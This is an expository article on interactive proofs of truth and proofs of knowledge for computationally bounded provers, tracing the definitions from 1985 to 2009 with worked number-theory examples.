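# Proofs of Knowledge and Proofs of Truth When the Prover Has Limited Computing Power

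## What a proof of truth shows and what it leaves out (1985)

In computer science, an interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of something. The verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects. In a proof of truth, acceptance shows that a mathematical statement holds, while in a proof of knowledge it shows that the prover knows something, such as the solution to a problem. Cryptographers and logicians began to separate the two in the 1980s, and the difference matters most when the prover has no more computing power than the verifier.

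*Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, Tompa's short digest of the early work, begins with an associate who hands over a 500-digit number N and claims to know its prime factorization, but refuses to reveal the factors. A primality test quickly shows that N is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but the recipient's factoring programs fail to find them. The recipient is therefore certain that N has such divisors but does not know whether the associate knows them.

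### Composite, with the factors unknown

It may seem odd that anyone could establish that a number has factors without finding one. A small case shows how. Let N = 91. By a theorem of Fermat's, if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then $a^{N-1}$ leaves the remainder 1 on division by N. Take a = 2. Repeated squaring gives the remainders of $2^2, 2^4, 2^8, 2^{16}, 2^{32}$ and $2^{64}$ on division by 91: they are 4, 16, 74, 16, 74 and 16. Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2,

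$$2^{90} \equiv 16 \cdot 16 \cdot 74 \cdot 4 \equiv 64 \pmod{91}.$$

A prime would have given 1. Hence 91 is composite, and the calculation has produced neither 7 nor 13. (A sharp reader can still get a factor out of the result, because 64 − 1 = 63 shares the divisor 7 with 91. That is an accident of small numbers. With two large primes picked at random it practically never happens.)

The result also depends on the choice of a. With 3 instead of 2, the remainder is 1, as it would be if 91 were prime, so the test is inconclusive. Practical tests therefore use several random values of a. They also check a stricter condition than Fermat's, because a few composite numbers pass his test for every a that shares no factor with them.

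An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input, which here is the number of digits. It runs in probabilistic polynomial time if it may also toss coins along the way. Computer scientists use these terms as a stand-in for "feasible", and for a 500-digit N it is easy to see why. Fermat's test needs about 1,660 squarings. Trial division may have to go through some $10^{250}$ candidates. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input; running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes. "Is N composite?" belongs to BPP. (In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test that needs no coins at all.)

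Factoring, by contrast, has no published polynomial-time method for an ordinary computer. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, using a known algorithm and about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). In November there were rumours that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that relies on 617-digit numbers. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026) reviewed official statements up to early December and found no government, company or research team that had announced such a break. If someone did find a fast method, Tompa's case would no longer be relevant, because the recipient and any associate could each find the factors alone.

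### The definition of 1985

Anyone given 91 and its factor 7 can confirm with one division that 91 is composite. A string that makes a statement quick to check, as 7 does here, is called a witness. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gives the standard definition. An NP relation R is a set of pairs (x, w) in which the length of w is at most some polynomial in the length of x, and for which a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a given pair belongs to R. If (x, w) is in R, then w is a witness for x. Each NP relation defines a set of true statements, which are exactly those that have a witness, and NP is the class of all such sets.

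What counts as a witness depends on R. If R pairs a number with a base for which it fails Fermat's test, then 2 is a witness that 91 is composite. The recipient of Tompa's N soon holds a witness of this kind. The associate claims to know a witness under a different relation, which pairs a number with a proper factor. Saying that someone "knows a witness" therefore requires specifying the relation, and from here on R is the one with factors.

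Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) pointed out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* that NP already contains an idea of proof. A powerful prover finds w and writes it down, and a polynomial-time verifier checks it. They compared this to a proof in a book, whose author has to answer every possible question in advance. They wanted to capture proofs given in a classroom, where listeners can interrupt. In their interactive proofs, the prover and verifier therefore take turns sending messages, and the verifier can toss coins that the prover does not see.

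The statement at issue has the form "x belongs to L", where L is a set of strings, such as the composite numbers written in binary. The verifier V runs in probabilistic polynomial time. The prover P has unlimited computing power. The pair (P, V) is an interactive proof for L if it meets two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If x belongs to L, then V accepts after talking to P, except with negligible probability.
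- **Soundness.** If x does not belong to L, then V accepts with at most negligible probability, whatever prover P\* takes the place of P.

A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it falls below $n^{-c}$ once the input length n is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $n^{-100}$ is not. The verifier does not need to trust the prover or know its program. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that it is enough for the verifier to trust its own coins.

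Their first example concerns squares. A number y is a square modulo N if some $z^2$ leaves the same remainder as y on division by N. It is easy to tell squares from non-squares if you know the factors of N, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general without them. Suppose the claim is that 5 is not a square modulo 91. The verifier picks a random r that has no factor in common with 91 and tosses a coin. It sends $r^2$ modulo 91 on heads and $5r^2$ modulo 91 on tails. If r = 10, the message is 9 or 45. The prover must reply with the result of the toss.

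The claim is true in this example, so 9 is a square and 45 is not, and a prover with unlimited power can tell how the coin landed every time. If the claim were false, both kinds of message would be random squares with exactly the same distribution, and even a prover with unlimited power could only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

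At the end, the verifier has established that 5 is not a square modulo 91. The prover may have factored 91, or squared every number below 91 and kept a list, but the method makes no difference under the definition.

The same paper introduced zero knowledge, the property it is best known for. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true, even if the verifier breaks the rules. More precisely, the verifier could have efficiently generated by itself something that no efficient test can distinguish from what it sees in the conversation.

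### A proof that needs no prover

Now let L be the set of composite numbers. Suppose the prover sends nothing, and the verifier runs a primality test on N and accepts if the test shows N to be composite. Both conditions hold, so this fully meets the 1985 definition of an interactive proof. Goldwasser and colleagues noted more generally in 1989 that every set a probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm can recognise has a proof system in which the prover does nothing.

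Tompa's associate could thus take part in a valid proof that N is composite without saying anything. The verifier would also accept if a stranger who had never seen N replaced the associate.

This follows from what the two conditions cover, and the definition works as intended. Soundness applies to every possible prover, but only when the statement is false, while completeness applies to true statements only when the prover is the prescribed P. If the statement is true and the prover is someone else, such as a party that has no factor of N, neither condition applies, and the verifier may accept or reject.

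Under the 1985 definition, a proof that a number has a full prime factorization shows even less. Every whole number above 1 has one, so the statement is always true. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987) observed in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* that in such cases the definition reduces to the rule that the verifier should always accept.

### Why the prover's knowledge seemed beside the point

It was natural to leave out the prover's knowledge when the prover had unlimited computing power, because such a prover can find a witness for any true NP statement by brute force. It lists every string up to the permitted length, runs the polynomial-time check on each, and stops at the first one that passes. For a 500-digit composite number, this means at most about $10^{250}$ trial divisions, which no real machine could finish but an unlimited prover could. The unlimited prover therefore always knows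 a factor of any composite number it is given. Feige and colleagues write that an infinitely powerful prover "knows everything about its inputs by definition".

The logicians' notion of knowledge led to the same conclusion. In the formal theories of the time, an agent knows whatever must be true given what it has seen. A number determines its prime factors, so an agent who sees the number "implicitly" knows them. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, used this case to show that the notion was too generous, because the agent may have no feasible way to find the factors. Bellare and Goldreich (1992) strongly disagreed that the question of what a prover knows is empty when the prover is unlimited, and drew up a definition that covers such provers. But if "knows" simply means "can compute", the question is empty for them.

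It is a little surprising that Goldwasser and colleagues stopped there, since they insisted in the same paper that knowledge is relative to computing resources. They applied this principle to the verifier, measuring how much knowledge a verifier with limited time gains from the conversation. The prover's own limits hardly matter for that measure.

Real provers have limited computing power, so the associate can't learn the factors by computing them from the number. Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*, describe the usual solution: the prover privately computes some large primes, multiplies them, and sends out the product, which is easy to compute but hard to factor. The primes are the prover's private input, meaning information that the prover has at the start and the verifier doesn't. Tompa and Woll add that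 when both parties work under the same time limit, this input is the prover's only advantage. The journal version of the 1985 paper also notes, in a parenthesis, that in a practical protocol the prover would need some additional information to play its part efficiently.

Two associates have identical computers and the same 500-digit number N. One multiplied two primes to get N and kept the primes, while the other copied N from a website. The statement "N is composite" is equally true whichever of them presents it, and the verifier can confirm it without help from either. Only one of them knows the factors, and the verifier cannot learn which one by studying N, because even factoring N would only give the verifier the factors.

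Whether a statement is true and whether a prover knows a witness for it are separate questions. If the prover knows a witness, the statement must be true, since nobody can know a proper factor of a prime. But a statement can be true without the prover knowing a witness. The calculation with $2^{90}$ showed that 91 is composite, but it did not show that any prover knew a factor. *Proof of All* (2019), an introduction to verifiable computation, describes proving that a number has prime factors and proving that someone knows them as "two entirely different ordeals".

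At the time, it was easy to confuse proving that a theorem is true with proving that one knows a proof of it. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) told the International Congress of Mathematicians that a zero-knowledge proof gives convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it, as though the two always came together. Goldwasser and colleagues had already raised the question of what the prover knows in 1985, in a part of their paper headed "A parenthetical section". They imagined a machine that picks two primes, multiplies them, erases them and outputs the product, and asked what it could mean to say that the machine knew the factorization. They answered informally and left the details to a later version.

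## The first definitions of a proof of knowledge (1985–1987)

The informal 1985 definition, as Feige and colleagues restate it, was that a machine knows a string if some polynomial-time machine M with complete control over the first machine can interact with it and then print the string. Under this definition, the machine that erases its primes still knows the factorization, because M can run it again with the same coin tosses and stop it just before the erasure.

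This treats a machine's knowledge as whatever an outsider with enough control over the machine could extract from it. A verifier lacks that control and takes part in only one conversation, and the 1985 remark left open what the verifier may conclude from that conversation.

### Blum's locked boxes

The gap is easy to see in the protocol about graphs that Blum presented in 1986. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of the pairs. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Such a route is quick to check, but nobody has published an efficient way to find one in every graph that has one.

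Take a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and lines AB, BC, CD, DA and AC. The prover knows the cycle A–B–C–D–A. In each round it shuffles the nodes into four numbered boxes, for example A into box 3, B into box 1, C into box 4 and D into box 2. It also prepares a box for each of the six pairs of numbers, and puts a 1 inside if a line joins the two nodes and a 0 if not. Only the box for the pair 1 and 2 holds a 0 here, since no line joins B and D. The prover then locks all ten boxes, and the verifier tosses a coin to choose one of two requests:

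- The prover opens every box, and the verifier checks that the contents describe the graph.
- The prover opens only the pair boxes along its cycle, which are 3–1, 1–4, 4–2 and 2–3. The verifier checks that each holds a 1. It sees a cycle through all four boxes, but not which node is in which box.

The parties can use encryption in place of physical boxes. Blum's theorem is that a prover who does not know a Hamiltonian cycle passes k rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$. He adds that the same method works for any theorem provable in a formal system such as *Principia Mathematica*.

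Blum argues in two sentences that a prover who does not know a cycle has to guess each request in advance, and fails if it guesses wrong even once. A cheating prover can prepare for one request by locking up the real graph, or for the other by locking up an invented cycle. Presumably it cannot prepare for both because it would then know a cycle, but this step needs a definition of knowing, which Blum did not give.

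### A prover with a private tape

In their 1987 definition, Feige and colleagues restricted both parties to probabilistic polynomial time and gave the prover a private tape. The tape holds a witness if one exists and is blank otherwise, and the prover cannot query it for anything else. A cheating prover has no access to the tape. The 1988 journal version also gives a cheating prover a tape, which can hold any string. This is more realistic because a cheating prover may have partial information, such as half the digits of a factor.

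Discrete logarithms are another case in which a witness always exists. Let Q be a prime and g a number whose powers give every number from 1 to Q − 1 modulo Q. The discrete logarithm of x is the power to which g must be raised to get x modulo Q. With Q = 7 and g = 3, the first six powers leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number that is not a multiple of 7 has a discrete logarithm. Finding it is hard when Q is large. A proof of truth is still trivial, as with factorization, because the verifier only has to check that x is not a multiple of Q.

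### Showing square roots to prove that one can factor

Before defining anything, Feige and colleagues worked through five cases. In each, N is the product of two large primes, and the prover claims to know the primes and supports the claim by showing square roots modulo N. At this stage they asked only whether the verifier should believe the claim, and did not require zero knowledge.

The cases rely on Rabin's result that taking square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N. Tompa's *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge (A Digest)* gives the argument. Suppose $s^2$ and $t^2$ leave the same remainder modulo N, but s is neither t nor −t modulo N. Then N divides (s − t)(s + t) but divides neither s − t nor s + t, so s + t shares a proper factor with N. For N = 91, both $3^2$ and $10^2$ leave the remainder 9, and 10 + 3 = 13 is a factor of 91.

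This gives a way to factor N with the help of anyone who can take square roots modulo N. If N is 91, for example, you can pick 3, send its square, 9, and ask for a root. The roots of 9 are 3, 10, 81 and 88. The helper cannot tell which one you started from, so half the time you get 10 or 81, either of which gives you a factor. The other two don't help, because 88 is just −3 modulo 91. About a quarter of all numbers are squares modulo such an N, so a prover who knows its prime factors can supply roots for about a quarter of the numbers in a random list.

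Suppose first that the prover takes the list from its own random tape. The verifier should not trust the prover, because a cheat can pick 10, square it, and claim that the result, 9, was the next number on the tape.

Next, suppose the verifier chooses the random numbers. It gets back roots for about a quarter of them but cannot use them to factor N, because it has no roots of its own to compare them with. A second verifier could instead have sent squares of numbers it had chosen, and would then have found the factors. Since the prover cannot tell the two verifiers apart, Feige and colleagues conclude that even the first should believe the claim. A prover who really has the primes would notice if every number in the list were a square, but the second verifier only needs to plant one square among otherwise random numbers. A prover who usually returns roots for a quarter of a random list will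 usually return a root for that square too.

It is less clear whether the prover knows the primes if the verifier sends random numbers $r$ and the prover returns square roots of $f(r)$, where $f$ is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The verifier can no longer make the prover take the root of a square it chose. It can compute $3^2 = 9$, but it cannot find an $r$ with $f(r) = 9$. The prover may well know the primes, but nobody has a way to extract them from it, and Feige and colleagues advise the verifier to be wary.

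That caution is justified if $f(r) = r^2$. This function is probably one-way when the factors of N are secret, but it makes cheating easy. If the verifier sends 10, the prover has to give a square root of $10^2$ and can just return 10.

Their last function is $f(r) = ar^2 + b$, where a and b are not zero. A modified verifier can still plant a square, although the function seems to block both that and the cheat. Pollard and Schnorr had found a polynomial-time method for solving $ar^2 + b = y^2$ modulo N without the factors, so the verifier can prepare an r together with a root y of $f(r)$. With a = 2, b = 1 and N = 91, it might send r = 2, because 2 · 4 + 1 = 9 and it already has the root 3. If the prover answers 10, the verifier has a factor of 91. The verifier should therefore believe the claim, although the same conversation would have looked unconvincing without Pollard and Schnorr's result.

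In the convincing cases, the actual verifier never obtains the factors. The prover counts as knowing them if some efficient questioner, whom the prover could not tell apart from the verifier, would have obtained them.

### From failed definitions to one that works

Let R now be any NP relation, with input x and witness w. We cannot reuse the 1985 definition by letting L be the set of inputs whose witness is "known". No such set exists, because the verifier should accept a 500-digit N from the associate who kept its prime factors and reject the same N from the one who copied it from a website.

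Stating the conditions in terms of the prover instead gives a definition that is too strict. The verifier must almost always accept the honest prover, which has w on its tape, and almost never accept a prover without access to that tape. But infinitely many composite numbers are even, for example, and for these a cheating prover can find the factor 2 itself and then do exactly what the honest prover does. The verifier has no grounds for rejecting it, because the cheating prover does know a factor by then.

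So the conditions should be that the verifier accepts provers that know w and rejects those that do not. Feige and colleagues tried these conditions with the informal meaning of "know" from 1985, and both failed.

That meaning is so broad that a prover may not even be "aware" of what it knows. The witness may be in a part of its code that it never reads, or appear on its work tape for a moment, or emerge only when M runs the prover many times with altered tapes and combines the results. No particular verifier can be expected to notice knowledge of this kind, so the demand that it accept every prover that knows w is hopeless. The other half of the definition, that a prover that does not know w should not convince this particular verifier, is in their view a tautology, because such a prover cannot demonstrate w to anybody, whatever control they have over it.

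Their solution drops the demand that the verifier recognise all knowledge. It must accept the honest prover with overwhelming probability, and a second condition covers any prover that convinces it often enough. In the 1988 version, with P\* for the prover, r for its random tape and k for its private tape, the second condition is:

$$\forall a\ \exists M\ \forall b\ \forall P^*\ \exists c\ \forall x \text{ with } |x|>c\ \ \forall r\ \forall k:$$

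$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x] > |x|^{-a}\ \Longrightarrow\ \Pr[M(P^*, r, k) \text{ outputs a witness for } x] > 1-|x|^{-b}.$$

The number a sets how often a prover must succeed before the condition applies. With a = 2 and an input of length 1,000, the threshold is one in a million. The number b sets how reliable M must be, and c excludes short inputs. The first probability depends only on the verifier's coin tosses, because the prover's random tape is fixed. Bellare and Goldreich later criticised the definition because it does not apply to provers that succeed too rarely to meet such a threshold, and they proposed a replacement.

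M comes before P\* and x in the formula, so a single M must work for every prover and every long input. If M could be chosen after x, the condition would be trivial, because for each composite number there is a short program that ignores the prover and prints one of the number's factors. If M could be chosen after the prover, it might contain the location of a witness in that prover's code. Feige and colleagues call such knowledge "accidental". A single M for all provers cannot depend on such details, so there is little point in having it study the prover's program. For Feige and colleagues' purposes, M only needs to reset the prover and run it again. They call M an interrogator. Later papers call it a knowledge extractor and the resetting rewinding.

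### How the interrogator recovers Blum's cycle

This definition let Feige and colleagues supply the step that Blum's proof had left out. Once the prover's random tape is fixed, the prover's behaviour depends only on the verifier's requests, so all possible conversations form a tree. Each vertex is a point where the prover has just locked its boxes, with one branch for each of the verifier's two possible requests. After every branch on which the prover answers badly is cut off, along with everything below it, the verifier accepts on exactly those paths that still run from the top of the tree to the bottom.

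With 20 rounds there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 paths. If the verifier accepts with probability 1/1,000, it accepts on about 1,049 of them. Any two of these accepting paths separate at some vertex, where the prover correctly answers both requests about the same locked boxes.

M finds such a vertex by walking down from the top. It makes one request, resets the prover, and makes the other. If both answers are correct, M stops. If only one is correct, M follows that branch to the next round and repeats. At least one answer is always correct, because otherwise no path would have survived. Blum's protocol has as many rounds as x has symbols, and M may have to replay all the earlier rounds after each reset, so the search takes a number of steps proportional to $|x|^2$.

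In the four-node example, one answer shows that the cycle runs through boxes 3–1–4–2–3. The other shows that these boxes contain A, B, C and D in that order. Together they give A–B–C–D–A. Neither answer would have been enough alone, and the verifier gets only one of them in each round, which is why the protocol can be zero-knowledge even though M can recover the cycle. (The argument also needs encryption that the prover cannot reopen with different contents. The 1987 proof allows for a tiny chance that a prover gets away with a faulty scheme.)

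The result covers every problem in NP, since one can efficiently translate any NP statement into the claim that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, and translate such a cycle back into a witness for the original statement.

A verifier can accept a prover that does not know a witness. A prover with no cycle still has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing 20 coin tosses correctly. Feige and colleagues write in the 1987 paper that an acceptance is "circumstantial evidence" that the prover's success rate on this input is high enough for M to work. The verifier cannot really test that assumption, so one acceptance should not be enough to prove anything firm about the prover's knowledge. The weight of the evidence also depends on how many impostors are trying. If a million impostors make one attempt each, about one should succeed.

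### Knowing whether a statement is true

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof reveals that the statement is true, but Feige and colleagues showed that a proof of knowledge can hide whether it is true.

A set is in co-NP if every string outside it has a quickly checkable witness. If a set is in both NP and co-NP, every string therefore has a witness that shows whether it is in the set. For example, 5 is not a square modulo 91, and the factor 7 is a witness. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 5 is not a square modulo 7 and cannot be one modulo 91. If 5 were a square modulo 91, a square root would be a witness.

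The construction joins the two conditions with an "or", so the new relation accepts w if it is a witness either that x belongs to the set or that it does not. Some w always satisfies this relation, so Blum's protocol would be pointless as a proof of truth, but it still works as a proof of knowledge. The prover translates whichever witness it has into a Hamiltonian cycle in the same graph, and the verifier is convinced that the prover knows the answer without learning what it is. Feige and colleagues illustrate this with an example they admit is "technically inaccurate", in which a mathematician in the 1980s proves that he has settled Fermat's last theorem without revealing whether he found a proof or a counterexample.

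For this application they strengthened the definition of zero knowledge to require that the conversation can be imitated on every input, whether or not a witness exists. This can only work where one can efficiently decide whether a witness exists, since otherwise the prover's participation would reveal whether one does.

### Tompa and Woll's definition

The definition that Tompa and Woll published in the same year speaks of a proof that the prover "can compute" a witness. For each prover P\* there must be an algorithm C that takes P\*'s history as input, meaning the common input, the private input, the coin tosses P\* has read and the messages it has received. The requirement is

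$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts and } C \text{ fails to output a witness}] \le \varepsilon,$$

for some fixed ε below 1.

In this definition, the algorithm C may depend on the prover P\*, which Feige and colleagues ruled out. The requirement is weaker but not trivial, because C must work for every input and every private string, and there are too many of these for C to store all the answers. In Tompa and Woll's proofs, C just runs P\* on the possible questions and combines the replies, so the same method works for all provers.

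A protocol for square roots illustrates the bound. The prover knows a root t of x modulo N. It picks a random r and sends $y = r^2$. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a root of either y or xy. Suppose N = 91, x = 9, t = 10 and r = 2. The prover sends 4, then answers 2 if asked for a root of y, or 20 if asked for a root of xy, since 20² leaves the remainder 36 = 9 · 4. Anyone with both answers can divide 20 by 2 to get 10, a root of x. For a given y, either P\* can answer both questions, and C finds a root of x, or it can answer at most one, and the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2. So ε = 1/2 for one round. Tompa and Woll prove that k rounds reduce this to $ε^k$, provided that witnesses are easy to check. They had considered requiring C to succeed whenever the acceptance probability exceeds ε, which is closer to the condition of Feige and colleagues, but this seemed inadequate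 for the proof.

Discrete logarithms and graph isomorphism (whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes) allow proofs of the same form. In each case, one can turn the given problem into a random problem of the same kind, and a solution to either the given problem or the random one yields a solution to the other. These proofs cover far fewer problems than Blum's protocol, but they are zero-knowledge without any assumption about encryption.

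Tompa and Woll also show formally that a proof of knowledge can serve as a proof of truth. If x has no witness, C cannot output one, so the verifier accepts with probability at most ε.

Feige and colleagues used a similar protocol to let people prove who they are. A user picks several secret numbers, inverts their squares modulo a public N, and publishes the results, each with a random sign. In each round, the user picks a random number and sends its square, also with a random sign. The verifier names some of the secret numbers, and the user returns the random number multiplied by them. If the user gave correct answers to two requests that differed in only one secret number, for the same square, dividing the answers would reveal that secret. With five secret numbers and four rounds, an impostor succeeds about once in a million attempts. They counted 12 multiplications on average, compared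 with about 1,000 for a scheme based on RSA encryption. They thought the odds were good enough for credit cards and ID badges, where a failed attempt has unpleasant consequences.

The square-root protocol alone is not enough for the associate with the 500-digit number, because knowing a root of one particular square does not mean knowing the factors of N. Tompa reaches the solution in three steps. In the first, the verifier squares a random t and the associate returns a root. This convinces the verifier, but half the time it also reveals the factors. In the second, the associate instead uses the square-root protocol to prove that it knows a root without revealing it. A dishonest verifier could still send a number it had not obtained by squaring, and learn from the associate's willingness to continue that the number is a square. In the third, the verifier first proves, by the same protocol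 with the roles reversed, that it knows a root of the number it sent. This proof is also zero-knowledge, so it does not help an associate who cannot take square roots.

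## Why a bounded prover's proof concerns its own state (1987–2009)

The two 1987 definitions describe algorithms that print witnesses, and Fischer and Zuck noted that year that neither explicitly refers to knowledge. Computer scientists who studied networks already had a formal definition of knowledge, which they used to reason about messages. For example, a sender that receives an acknowledgement knows that its packet has arrived and can send the next one. This definition works well for such cases, but it handles knowledge of a number's factors badly. Attempts to repair it help explain what a verifier can learn from a prover no more powerful than itself.

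### What holds in every compatible state

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, set out the definition in detail. Each agent in a network has a local state, which may include what it started with and the messages it has sent and received. A global state covers all the agents at one moment. If an agent's local state is the same in two global states, the agent cannot distinguish them. It knows a fact φ if φ holds in every global state that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Writing $g' \sim_i g$ when agent i cannot distinguish g′ from g, and $K_i\varphi$ for "i knows φ", the definition is

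$$g \models K_i\varphi \iff g' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } g' \sim_i g.$$

A card puzzle in a survey by Pucella (2013), *Knowledge and Security*, shows the definition at its best. Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards, but Eve hears everything they say. Suppose Alice holds 1, 2 and 3, Betty holds 4, 5 and 6, and Eve holds 7. Alice announces that her hand is one of these seven:

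$$123,\quad 145,\quad 167,\quad 246,\quad 257,\quad 347,\quad 356.$$

Betty can rule out every hand that contains one of her own cards. Only 123 is left, so she knows Alice's hand. Eve can rule out only the hands that contain the 7. Four remain, and each of the cards 1 to 6 appears in exactly two of them, so for each of these cards she cannot tell whether Alice holds it. Betty then announces that Eve has the 7. Alice can now work out Betty's hand, but Eve already knew her own card. A faster computer would not help Eve, because she doesn't have enough information to locate any of the other six cards.

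Factoring is different because a number's factors are the same in every global state. By this definition, anyone who sees a number knows its factors, so both associates know the prime factors of the 500-digit N, including the one who copied N from a website.

This is a case of what logicians call logical omniscience. It follows from two of the rules that Halpern and Moses list for knowledge: an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ, and an agent knows everything that holds throughout the system. Under these rules, even an agent whose local state never changes, and which therefore cannot tell any two situations apart, knows every theorem of arithmetic.

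Halpern and Moses were aware of this. They pointed out that an agent can know something in their sense without computing it, and they did not think there was one correct definition. They suggested that, for some purposes, one might say a processor knows only what is written in a particular part of its memory. They added that if knowledge is supposed to match what processors can actually do, its definition often has to depend on computing power.

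### A machine that may answer "?"

The first of Fischer and Zuck's two changes was to define knowledge of values as well as facts. A prover in the square-root protocol wants to show that it knows one of the four roots of 9 modulo 91, such as 3 or 10. Knowing a root is more than knowing that 9 is a square, or knowing, for each digit position, a digit that one of the roots has there. For example, the first digit of 10 and the second digit of 03 give 13, which is not a root of 9 modulo 91.

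Their second change brought in feasibility. Let f be a function that gives, for each global state g, the set of correct values, such as the square roots of y modulo N. Let $v_i(g)$ be the local state of agent i, and let M be a machine that runs in probabilistic polynomial time. They call M a feasible knowledge generator for f if

$$M(v_i(g)) \in f(g) \cup \{?\} \quad \text{for every global state } g.$$

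The machine M may output "?", meaning "I don't know", but it may never output a wrong value. Agent i knows f at g relative to M if M outputs something other than "?" there. When the agent's knowledge concerns a fact rather than a function, M outputs "true" or "?", and outputs "true" only when the fact holds. Relative knowledge always implies knowledge in the older sense, because M reads only the agent's local state. M therefore gives the same answer in all the global states that the agent cannot distinguish, and any answer other than "?" must be right in each of them.

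The "?" makes room for a kind of knowledge that matters a great deal for provers. If taking square roots modulo N is infeasible, it seems that a bounded prover can never know one. But suppose the prover has a secret tape with a number s on it. M can square s and compare the result with y. If y is 9, N is 91 and the tape holds 10, the square is 100, which leaves 9, so M outputs 10. If the tape holds 11, the square leaves 30, and M outputs "?". The prover has no method for taking square roots. It merely happens to hold a root of this particular y, and Fischer and Zuck thought that this might be the essence of what a prover knows in an interactive proof. They called it accidental knowledge. (Feige and colleagues had used the same word for something else, a witness that an interrogator finds only because its designer knew where to look in one prover's code.)

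Moses had proposed a stricter repair, under which an efficient algorithm must decide from the local state, in every case, whether the agent knows the fact. Fischer and Zuck rejected this for cryptography because it leaves out accidental knowledge. When y is a square modulo N, anyone who sees y and N knows this in the older sense, so Moses's algorithm would have to tell squares from non-squares for all y and N. No one knows an efficient way to do that without the factors of N. A prover with 10 on its tape would therefore not know that 9 is a square modulo 91, although it can check this with one multiplication.

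Knowledge relative to a machine M has a loophole if M can be chosen after the input, because M can then contain the answer. Suppose M contains the factors of one 500-digit N and outputs "?" for every other input. Relative to this M, the associate who copied N from a website knows its factors, so the qualifier "relative to M" cannot be dropped. Feige and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing M before the input. A claim about relative knowledge becomes interesting only when the same M works for a wide range of inputs.

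In Fischer and Zuck's theorem on the square-root protocol, it does. Let Q be whatever feasible program the prover runs. There is a machine $M_Q$ that works for every y and every N. It takes the prover's local state at the end, reconstructs the whole conversation, and then replays it once for each round with the verifier's coin for that round reversed. If the prover answers correctly both times in some round, the two answers give $M_Q$ a root of y, as in Tompa and Woll's proof. When the verifier accepts after t rounds, the theorem gives

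$$B_v^{\,1-\delta}\,K_p^{\,1-\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{y}\,, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{2^t\,\varepsilon}.$$

The formula means that the verifier believes with confidence 1 − δ that the prover can compute a square root of y with probability at least 1 − ε. After 20 rounds, setting ε to 1/1,024 makes δ equal to 1/1,024 as well. The formula makes explicit that the verifier ends up with a belief about the prover's knowledge, a point the 1987 definitions leave implicit. The statement that y has a square root follows from the formula but does not appear in it.

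A confidence of 1 − δ measures how reliable the test is over all runs, not how likely the verifier is to be right once it has accepted. Fischer and Zuck illustrate belief with an instrument that is right in 90% of places about whether there is oil underground. Alice uses it in a yard where 1% of places have oil. Out of 1,000 places, it gives 9 correct positive readings and 99 false ones, so a positive reading is right only once in 12. Like the 90% figure, the proof of the theorem covers all runs together, bounding how often the verifier accepts a prover that falls short. An impostor will guess all 20 coin tosses rarely enough to stay well within that bound, but on a run where this happens, the verifier's belief is false.

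The machine $M_Q$ also differs from one prover to the next, so a verifier that does not know which program it faces can rely only on a suitable machine existing for each one. A prover cannot always tell what it knows in this sense, because if M tosses coins, it can be hard to compute whether M's chance of answering "?" is just above or just below the permitted limit. Fischer and Zuck did not regard this as a serious defect.

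### What a verifier can gain from a prover no faster than itself

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) turned to interactive proofs as a whole in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*. According to Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, the 1988 paper defined interactive proofs using a notion called practical knowledge, but left open which formula about knowledge captures zero knowledge exactly.

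Here, a weak interactive proof means one whose prover is bounded. The definitions of 1985 are enough for a short argument that such a proof is pointless unless the prover starts with something the verifier lacks.

Let L be a set of strings, and suppose that a bounded prover P, given only the public input x, can convince the verifier V whenever x belongs to L. Both programs run in probabilistic polynomial time, so the verifier can simulate the whole interaction itself and check whether V accepts. Completeness ensures that V almost always accepts if x belongs to L, and V almost never accepts otherwise, because soundness holds against every prover, including P. The verifier can therefore decide in polynomial time whether x belongs to L, without a prover and with only a tiny chance of error, which means that L is in BPP.

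Conversely, every set in BPP has an interactive proof in which the prover does nothing, as in the case of composite numbers. So without private inputs, weak interactive proofs exist for exactly the sets in BPP. The argument applies soundness only to P, which is bounded, so it also covers protocols that a more powerful prover could cheat.

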